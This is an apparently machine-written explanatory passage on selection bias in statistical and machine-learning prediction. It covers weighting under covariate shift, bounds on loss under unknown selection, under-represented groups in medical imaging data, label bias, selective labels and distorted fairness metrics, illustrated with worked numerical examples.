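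Zadrozny argued that correcting a model's evaluation matters even more than correcting its training. Suppose a predictor is wrong for 10 per cent of young people and 30 per cent of old people. If half of the population is young but 80 per cent of the test data are, the measured error rate is 14 per cent, while the true rate is 20 per cent. This happens even if the predictor is exactly P(y | x), because an error rate is an average over people. Weighting the test data with the weights from the earlier survey of young and old people gives the correct 20 per cent. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that if the model will be used in a different population, the evaluation has to correct for selection and for the difference between populations at once.

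### When the model cannot fit the true function

If the label is independent of selection given the features, P(y | x) is the same in the sample as in the population. Weighting the training data can still help because many models are too simple to represent the true function, and where they are wrong depends on how the training data are distributed.

Suppose the risk of a disease is 2 per cent at age 40, 4 per cent at 60 and 12 per cent at 80, and each age makes up a third of the population. In the sample the shares are 45, 45 and 10 per cent. An analyst fits a straight line by least squares.

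| | Age 40 | Age 60 | Age 80 | Average squared error in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 2 | 4 | 12 | – |
| Line without weights | 1.4 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| Line with weights | 1.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 2.0 |

The weighted line is the best straight line for the population, but it is still wrong, and at ages 40 and 60 it is further from the truth than the unweighted line. A model with a separate estimate for each age would converge to 2, 4 and 12 with or without weights, so weighting would only add noise. In this example, it makes 1,000 selected people about as informative as 620.

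Whether weighting the training data helps in large samples depends on whether the model can represent the true function. Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed this for simple parametric models in 2000, and Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues extended it to kernel ridge regression in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023). As the sample grows, kernel ridge regression approaches the best approximation it can represent under the weighted training distribution. If it can represent the true function exactly, the weights make no difference in the limit. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of such cases, ordinary maximum likelihood without weights achieves the best possible error rate. In certain worst cases where the model cannot represent the true function, the weighted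 version is optimal instead.

Zadrozny divided learning methods into "local" ones, which selection on features does not affect in large samples, and "global" ones, which it does. She counted logistic regression as local and illustrated this with data she had generated from a logistic function. But if the true function were not logistic, logistic regression would have the same problem as the straight line. In her test on census data, people under 30 were nine times as likely to enter the training set as older people. As this biased training set grew, selection harmed logistic regression less, but naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent given the label, got worse.

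Large neural networks can represent almost any function, so weights should matter less for them. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weights affected a network early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. But an analyst rarely knows how close her model is to the truth, so she may not know whether to use weights. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, avoid this choice by raising the weights to several powers, from 0 (no weighting) to 1 (full weighting), and averaging the resulting regressions in proportions that the data determine.

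### Where nobody was sampled

Weights cannot correct for groups missing from the sample, as with the trials that excluded high-risk patients. If the sample contains nobody aged 80, the straight line through the risks at 40 and 60 predicts 6 per cent at 80, half the true figure. A test set collected in the same way has nobody aged 80 either, so the analyst would not notice the error.

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) describes this problem in drug discovery, where a safety rule can prevent chemists from observing a compound's outcome at all. A model trained on the remaining compounds then has to extrapolate to the ones excluded as dangerous. Reweighting also fails if chemists excluded compounds because of unrecorded expert judgements, which is another case of an omitted variable. To learn about the excluded compounds, researchers have to test some of them or rely on assumptions about how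 the outcome depends on chemical structure.

### Accurate predictions and wrong effects

Knowing P(y | x) exactly isn't always enough to predict what would happen if someone changed X. In the first section's motivation example, enrolled people are more likely to earn well although the training programme has no effect on earnings. If only enrolment affects who enters the data, a predictor trained on the sample is correct, and a lender can rely on it to judge enrolled applicants.

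A ministry that interpreted the same predictions as the programme's effect would be badly wrong. More data or weighting would not correct the error, because both only bring the predictor closer to the population's P(y | x), which is itself confounded.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, warn of a danger that arises when people act on predictions. Suppose that a treatment raises survival from 20 to 50 per cent in patients with a certain marker, and that doctors have so far treated a third of them. A model trained on these records correctly predicts that 30 per cent survive. If the hospital then stops treating patients whose predicted survival is below 40 per cent, only 20 per cent of those with the marker survive. Their deaths seem to confirm the model's pessimism, although the decision to withhold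 treatment caused some of them.

### Bounding the error when some causes of selection are unknown

Weighting requires population data on every variable that affects selection, and developers of medical models rarely have these data. The Epic Sepsis Model, which American hospitals used to detect sepsis, was trained on data from three healthcare systems and later drew criticism for performing poorly elsewhere. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) derives an upper limit on a model's loss in the target population for developers who lack these data.

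They divide the causes of selection into a set A, whose joint distribution in the population is known (age and income, for example), and a set B of further causes for which it is not. For a finished model with loss ℓ on each person, the bound is

R ≤ E[w(a) · φ(x, y, a) · ℓ | S=1], with

w(a) = P(a) / P(a | S=1),

φ(x, y, a) = max_b P(x, y | a, b, S=1) / P(x, y | a, S=1).

The factor w is the usual weight for the known causes, and φ covers the unknown ones. Since A and B together separate the features and label from selection, P(x, y | a, b) is the same in the sample as in the population. The analyst does not know how common each value of B is in the population, but an average over B cannot exceed the maximum.

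Suppose that 10 per cent of employed people and 30 per cent of others are ill, and that a model calls everyone healthy. If 90 per cent of the sample is employed, the model's error rate in the sample is 12 per cent. If employment is the only cause of selection and the population's employment rate is unknown, the bound is 30 per cent, which would be the error rate if nobody had a job. If half of the population is employed, the true rate is 20 per cent. With more features, the maximum can come from different values of B for different combinations of features and label, and the bound can then exceed the loss in any possible population.

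The proof needs three assumptions:

1. The features and the label are independent of selection given A and B.
2. There is overlap for every combination of variables that occurs in the population.
3. The loss is never negative.

"Unknown" has a limited meaning here, because the sample must contain the variables in B and the analyst must know the population mean and variance of every candidate. The analyst then looks for selection weights that make the sample match those means and variances, and puts a variable into B if it clearly contributes to the weights. The first assumption fails if a cause of selection was not recorded or if selection depends directly on the label.

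Liu and colleagues first simulated selection in artificial data and among 255,612 participants in All of Us, so they knew the true loss. They measured log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. The table compares their bound with the best of four standard weighting methods. An estimate counts as valid if it is not noticeably below the true loss.

| Data and selection rule | Average excess of the bound | Bound valid | Best standard method valid |
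|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, linear | 0.05 | 89% | 63% |
| Artificial, non-linear | 0.06 | 90% | 50% |
| All of Us, linear | 0.01 | 91% | 80% |
| All of Us, non-linear | 0.06 | 97% | 82% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard methods because they estimate the true loss, not an upper limit on it, and so should fall below the true loss about half the time. The bound is also fairly loose. It exceeds the true loss by 0.06 on average, twice the minimum increase from selection that the researchers required when choosing tasks. With the non-linear rule in All of Us, the weights reduced the effective sample size to about 1/26 of the actual size. In a small test with normally distributed causes of selection, the bound fell below the true loss as much as the standard methods did, because the probability densities in φ were hard to estimate.

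They then tested the bound on real selection in MIMIC-IV, a database of more than 200,000 patients admitted through the emergency department of one American hospital, with All of Us as the target population. For models that predict high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound was close to the actual loss in All of Us, and the standard methods were much further off. This is encouraging, particularly because diabetes can bring people to hospital, which would violate the first assumption. But this comparison covered only two tasks, and All of Us consists of volunteers, so the loss measured there may differ from the loss in the country as a whole. For a third task, predicting death within eight hours, All of Us had no data to check the bound against.

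### Features that doctors measure only for some patients

Selection can also arise within a complete set of patients, when a model uses a test that doctors order only for some of them. One version of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation uses age, sex and a blood measure of kidney function. Another adds urine protein, which doctors often measure only when they have a reason to. Delord (2026) examines such extended models in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*.

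Let X be the routine features, Z the additional test, and S = 1 if a patient has a result for Z. An unobserved disease process U affects X, Z, the outcome Y, and symptoms W that the model does not use. If doctors order the test based only on X, the tested patients may be much older or sicker than the untested ones, but P(y | x) is the same for both groups. If doctors also consider W, the path S ← W ← U → Y stays open given X. A model of Y on X trained on the tested patients then overestimates the risk of the untested ones.

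Analysts often fill in missing values of Z with values predicted from X. Delord proves that this does not remove the error. If the analyst learns the distribution of Z from the measured patients, averaging the extended model's predictions over it gives

Σ_z P(y | x, z, S=1) P(z | x, S=1) = P(y | x, S=1).

This is the prediction of the model without Z, trained on the measured patients, so it has the same error. The formula has the same structure as Theorem 2 from 2014, but in that theorem the distribution of Z comes from external data.

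In simulations of 2,000 patients each, about half of whom were measured, selection on X alone caused almost no error. When symptoms determined who got the test, the model without Z overestimated the average risk of unmeasured patients by 5.25 percentage points, and the extended model with filled-in values overestimated it by 5.28. Even with the true values of Z, an error of 2.79 points remained, because Z captures only part of the disease process.

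Delord also studied 11,362 intensive care stays. Doctors had measured blood lactate, a sign of poor circulation, within the first day in 51 per cent of them. Of the measured patients, 18.4 per cent died in hospital, compared with 10.3 per cent of the others. The routine features explained most of this difference. A model trained on the measured patients predicted a death rate of 12.3 per cent for the others, about 2 points too high (95 per cent confidence interval 0.75 to 3.17). The error was again 2 points with filled-in lactate values.

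Unlike most selection bias, this error is easy to measure, because hospitals record the routine features and the outcome for everyone. Analysts can also check whether symptoms outside the model predict who gets the test. For example, 78 per cent of patients with lactate results were on a ventilator, against 44 per cent of those without. Delord recommends recalibrating the predictions separately for patients with and without the test, since a single correction cannot remove errors that differ between the two groups.

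## Data sets that under-represent some groups, 2017 to 2026

Predictors often make more mistakes for people who are rare in the training data. The usual advice is to collect more data from those people, but whether this helps depends on why the predictor is wrong. In one small example, it can go wrong in three ways.

A population is split equally between group a and group b. Among people with a certain feature (x = 1), the outcome is positive with probability 0.8 in group a and 0.4 in group b. The feature is equally common in both groups. A data set contains 1,000 people with x = 1, of whom 900 belong to group a.

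If the predictor uses group as a feature and only group affects who enters the data, the outcome is independent of selection within each group. By Theorem 1 of the 2014 paper, the sample then gives the correct probability of the outcome for each group. But the estimate for group b uses one-ninth as many cases as the estimate for group a, and its standard error is 4.9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a.

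A predictor that leaves out group has to give everyone with x = 1 the same probability. In the sample, that probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, but in the population it is 0.6. An analyst who knows that the groups are equally large can count each person from b five times and each person from a 0.56 times, which gives 0.6. This is correct on average, but 0.2 too low for a and 0.2 too high for b. Without the weights, the errors are 0.04 for a and 0.36 for b, so weighting mainly shifts the error from b to a.

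Now suppose that the predictor uses group, but people from b with a positive outcome are half as likely to enter the data as other people from b, perhaps because some sick people cannot reach the clinic. The positive rate for b in the sample is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25 instead of 0.4. More data from the same clinic make this estimate more precise but don't correct it, and group weights leave it unchanged. The analyst needs outside information about the outcome. If she knows that positive cases are half as likely to enter, she can double the sample odds from 1/3 to 2/3, which gives a rate of 0.4.

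### How much a group's share matters

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled the average loss for a group g as

loss_g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g,

where n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n the total number. Only the group's own cases reduce the first term, while anyone's cases reduce the second. No amount of data reduces δ_g. If p is the same for all groups, the average loss in the population is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is its share of the population.

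With p = 1 and equal σ, a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population should therefore make up 25 per cent of the data, because the first few cases from a small group reduce its loss much more than a few extra cases reduce the loss of a large group. In the example with groups a and b, the best sample has 55 per cent from b, because a probability of 0.4 is harder to estimate than one of 0.8. A sample with only 10 per cent from b has an average squared error more than three times as high as the best sample.

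Rolf and colleagues then trained models on five data sets, keeping the number of training cases fixed and varying the groups' shares. For photos, the average error rose sharply if fewer than 10 per cent or more than 80 per cent of the training images showed animals. For skin lesions, it rose if fewer than 20 per cent of the training images came from patients aged 55 or over. On the other three data sets (book reviews, online courses and census incomes), the average error depended less on the shares. But the errors for individual groups could change considerably even when the average did not.

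Weighting helped with images when one group was almost absent, but a better mix of training data helped more. Weighting made little difference for courses and incomes, and it made predictions of book ratings worse.

The researchers also tested whether a developer could use a small pilot sample to choose the shares for a larger one. With 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, the fitted formula picked shares that gave a lower loss for the worse-off genre than equal shares or population shares did. However, across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new sample of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82 per cent.

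### Men and women in chest X-rays

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020) is the best-known evidence from medicine. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained neural networks to detect 14 diseases in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They set the share of women in the training data to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. They kept the number of images the same, gave men and women equal numbers of cases of each disease, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits.

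They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. Models trained only on men did worse on women, and vice versa. Even when the minority sex made up 25 per cent of the training data, its average AUC was significantly lower than with balanced data. The result held for two other network designs and for CheXpert, a second public collection.

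With the total number of training images fixed, models trained on equal numbers of men and women diagnosed each sex about as well as models trained on that sex alone. Beyond a certain share of same-sex images, then, images of the other sex were about as useful as more images of the same sex.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, reanalysed the same two collections and found that the share of each sex in the training data explains only part of the gap. Models detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) better in men in the NIH data, even if they had trained only on women, but better in women in CheXpert. Large gaps between the sexes appeared only when the researchers tested models on NIH images, whichever collection they had trained on. Cropping out the lower two fifths of every image did not close the gap, although some researchers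 had suspected that breast tissue obscuring the lungs caused it.

Weng and colleagues conclude that unknown features of each data set drive the differences. One candidate is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. According to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), models in both collections were more likely to miss a pneumothorax in patients without a drain. If one sex has more untreated cases in a data set, models will perform worse on that sex, and adding images of patients of that sex with drains will not help.

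### Why some groups gain nothing from a larger share

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to predict which groups benefit from a larger share of the training data. They retrained the last layer of models that had been trained on a random part of a data set, using 11 samples of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100 per cent. The data sets covered chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments, and the groups were defined by attributes such as age, sex, type of image and source.

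Retraining a model on all of a group's data instead of none raised accuracy for that group by between 0 and 14 percentage points. A chest X-ray model worked equally well for older patients whether or not the retraining data included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source if retraining included none of them. The gain was not consistently larger for groups that were rare in the original training data, had poor results, or had few positive cases.

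Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's gain from a larger share of the data depends on how differently the model represents members of two groups who have the same label. In a test with handwritten digits, a network that sorted digits into even and odd could ignore their colour, so it could learn from red digits how to classify green ones. But it could not learn from digits under five how to classify higher ones. In the real data sets, groups that the model represented more differently gained more from a larger share.

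They also prove that if this difference is at most ε, changing the groups' shares can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. This holds for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases. For ordinary accuracy, it also requires positive cases to be equally common in both groups. They are not equally common in the example with a and b, and the bound fails there. A model that uses only x treats everyone with x = 1 the same, so ε is zero. The model classifies everyone as positive when trained on a alone and as negative when trained on b alone. Its accuracy for a drops from 80 to 20 per cent, while its overall accuracy drops only from 60 to 40 per cent.

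In a further test with two large radiology models, balancing the training data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by imaging procedure or view raised the average accuracy across groups by 2 to 3 percentage points. The result for sex seems to contradict Larrazabal and colleagues, but the set-ups differ. A model that has already learned from both sexes has less to gain from a balanced final round of training. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole networks or started from scratch, the groups' shares of the training data had up to ten times as large an effect.

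### Missing cases and wrong labels

A group can have plenty of cases in a data set and still be misrepresented. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, used causal graphs with a selection variable to distinguish three ways in which a medical image data set can differ between groups:

- **Prevalence:** the disease is more common in one group's data. For example, some racial groups may have less access to dermatologists, which distorts how common skin cancer appears to be among them.
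- **Presentation:** the same disease looks different, for example because doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage.
- **Annotation:** people with the same condition get different labels, for example because a language model extracts diagnoses from English reports more reliably than from Spanish ones.

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) expresses bias in a data set as differences between groups in P(y), P(x | y) and P(y | z), where x is the input, y the recorded label and z the true condition.

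Each difference can also be genuine. Alzheimer's disease is more common among older people, and a model should learn this. Jones and colleagues stress that the data alone cannot show whether a difference is genuine or distorted. In the example, the figure of 0.25 for group b could be the true probability or the result of missing positive cases. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, label biases are "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data", and checking for them usually requires medical experts or a dedicated study.

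For distorted prevalence, Jones and colleagues suggest collecting more data or rebalancing, and they note that the distortion may disappear with unlimited data. It does disappear if the image determines the diagnosis, because the data then contain fewer images of sick people from group b but label each one correctly. In the example, people with x = 1 can have either outcome, so the estimate stays at 0.25 however many people the analyst adds. For distorted labels, they recommend relabelling the data by a single standard, since any statistical correction needs strong assumptions about the errors.

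Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested the effect of wrong labels. They used 11 pairings of a medical image data set with a grouping by sex, age, race or skin type, and in each they relabelled a random 25 per cent of one group's positive cases as negative. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on correct labels.

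The loss of accuracy depended on how easily a model could recognise the group from the image. Sex was hard to recognise in photographs of the retina (AUC 0.64) and easy in chest X-rays (up to 0.99). Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination with an AUC below 0.9. Above that, accuracy for the mislabelled group generally fell further the easier the group was to recognise, while accuracy for the other group fell little.

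In the example, if a quarter of b's positive cases have the wrong label, b's positive rate in the data is 0.3 instead of 0.4. A model that can recognise b then predicts 0.3 for b. A model that cannot recognise b predicts 0.75 for everyone instead of 0.76, so the wrong labels hardly change its predictions, which were already far too high for b.

Adding data can also make a model worse if the source of the data selects on the label. Rolf and colleagues studied a skin lesion collection in which 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from a study with only benign lesions. On test images from the other studies, a model trained on all the images reached an AUC of 0.890, while one trained without the benign study reached 0.905.

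### Outcomes that only approved applicants reveal

A court learns who reoffends only among the defendants it released, just as the bank in the earlier examples sees defaults only on the loans it issued. Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this "selective labels" problem in 2017. The decision-maker may also have reacted to something the records leave out. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) repeats an example from the 2017 work, in which a judge sees whether a defendant's family has come to court.

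Goel and colleagues draw graphs for different kinds of past decisions, assuming that the decision does not change the outcome y. Theorem 1 of 2014 implies that P(y | x, g), the distribution of the outcome given the group g and the other recorded features x, is recoverable if an algorithm decided from x and g alone, but not if a human decided and also took into account an unrecorded factor that affects the outcome directly.

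A model without g has a further problem if g affects the outcome directly as well as the decision, because the P(y | x) in the data then differs from the one in the population. Goel and colleagues leave open whether another method could recover the population's P(y | x). By the same theorem, no method can do so without external data, because the path y ← g → S stays open.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges to address the problem of unrecorded factors. Suppose that two judges each receive 100 comparable defendants, and one releases 90 while the other releases 70. An analyst can start with the lenient judge's 90, have the model detain the 20 it rates riskiest, and compare reoffending among the remaining 70 with reoffending among the strict judge's 70. Everyone in both groups was released, so their outcomes are on record. But the comparison requires the two judges' cases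 to be alike, and it gives no information about the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

### When fairness measures mislead

Developers often compare rates across groups to check whether a model treats the groups equally. One common criterion, equal opportunity, requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of approval in every group, which means the model's true positive rate must be the same for each group.

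Suppose a lender's applicants come from two groups, a and b. Each group contains 500 people with high incomes, of whom 90 per cent would repay, and 500 with low incomes, of whom 50 per cent would. In the past, the lender approved everyone with a high income, 80 per cent of low-income applicants from a, and 20 per cent of those from b. A new model approves only applicants with high incomes.

| | Group a | Group b |
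|---|---|---|
| Would repay, high income | 450 | 450 |
| Would repay, low income | 250 | 250 |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 64% | 64% |
| Repaid in the lender's data, high income | 450 | 450 |
| Repaid in the lender's data, low income | 200 | 50 |
| True positive rate in the lender's data | 69% | 90% |

The model treats the two groups identically, but in the lender's data it seems to favour b. If the lender "corrects" this by rejecting 23 per cent of b's high-income applicants at random, both rates in its data become 69 per cent. But only 49 per cent of all creditworthy applicants in b would then get a loan, compared with 64 per cent in a.

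The graph is group → S ← income → repayment, with another arrow from income to the model's prediction. Conditioning on income blocks the path between repayment and S, so the repayment rates of 90 and 50 per cent in the data are correct. But a true positive rate conditions on repayment and group, not on income, which leaves the path prediction ← income → S open, so selection distorts the rate. The same path distorts another common fairness measure, the share of each group that the model approves, which is 50 per cent in both groups but 56 and 83 per cent in the lender's data. Comparing predicted and actual repayment among people with the same income and group remains valid.

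Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, proved that if past decisions gave creditworthy people in one group less benefit of the doubt, a model with equal true positive rates in the resulting data will generally disadvantage the same group again. In the example, that group is b, whose low-income applicants the lender rarely approved.

They illustrate this with police stops in New York. They trained a model to predict who is not carrying a weapon, and adjusted it to target 11 per cent of innocent people in each racial group among those stopped. They then reweighted the data to match the city's population by precinct and race. The estimated share of innocent people targeted was then 11 per cent for white people, 14 for black people, 15 for black Hispanic people and 20 for white Hispanic people.

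These figures are rough because they assume that, within a precinct and racial group, people the police stopped resemble everyone else in all other features, including officers' reasons for suspicion. People who were not stopped probably gave officers fewer reasons.

Goel and colleagues found similar gaps when they trained published fairness methods on data with missing rows. With one method, false positive rates differed between groups by less than 1 percentage point on the training data, but on test data they differed by 7 points for census incomes and 6 points for criminal records.

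A lender that has kept all applications can correct the rates by weighting each repaid loan by the inverse of its chance of approval. In the example, low-income borrowers count 1.25 times in a and 5 times in b, which brings both rates back to 64 per cent. Like all such weights, these require overlap and a record of everything that affected approval.

### More data, weights or separate models

The remedies have different effects in the example with groups a and b:

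| Remedy | Few cases from b | Group is not a feature | Positive cases from b are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data from b, collected in the same way | Makes b's estimate more precise | Brings 0.76 closer to 0.6 until b is half of the sample | b's estimate stays at 0.25 |
| Weights from known group shares | No more precise for b | Gives 0.6 | b's estimate stays at 0.25 |
| Group as a feature, or separate models | Already in use | Gives 0.8 and 0.4 | b's estimate stays at 0.25 |
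| Finding the missing cases, or knowing how common the outcome is in b | Not needed | Not needed | Gives 0.4 |

Collecting more data from an under-represented group is the right approach when the existing cases are representative of the group but too few. It often helps less than expected, because data from other groups can substitute for data from that group. Rolf and colleagues also warn that targeted collection can subject people to more surveillance or bypass their consent.

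When positive cases are missing, the developer has to change how the data are collected. A lender, for example, could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject.

Separate models avoid averaging over groups that differ, but each learns from fewer cases. If the probability is 0.8 in a and 0.4 in b, a separate estimate for b has a lower expected squared error than a pooled one once b has two cases. If the probability in a were 0.45, the pooled estimate would be better until b had about 100 cases. Rolf and colleagues found that including group as a feature can make results worse for very small groups, probably because the model has so few cases to learn what is specific to them.

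A compromise is to share most of the model across groups and let only some parts differ. A linear model with common slopes and a separate intercept for each group uses everyone's data to estimate the slopes, and only the intercept has to be estimated from the group's own cases.

Some developers instead train models to remove all information about group. Jones and Glocker prove that if the model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on, this either changes nothing or discards useful information. In the example, a model without group information can at best give everyone 0.6, although the correct figures are 0.8 and 0.4. Removing the information can help only if the link between group and outcome in the training data is an artefact that will be absent where the model is used.
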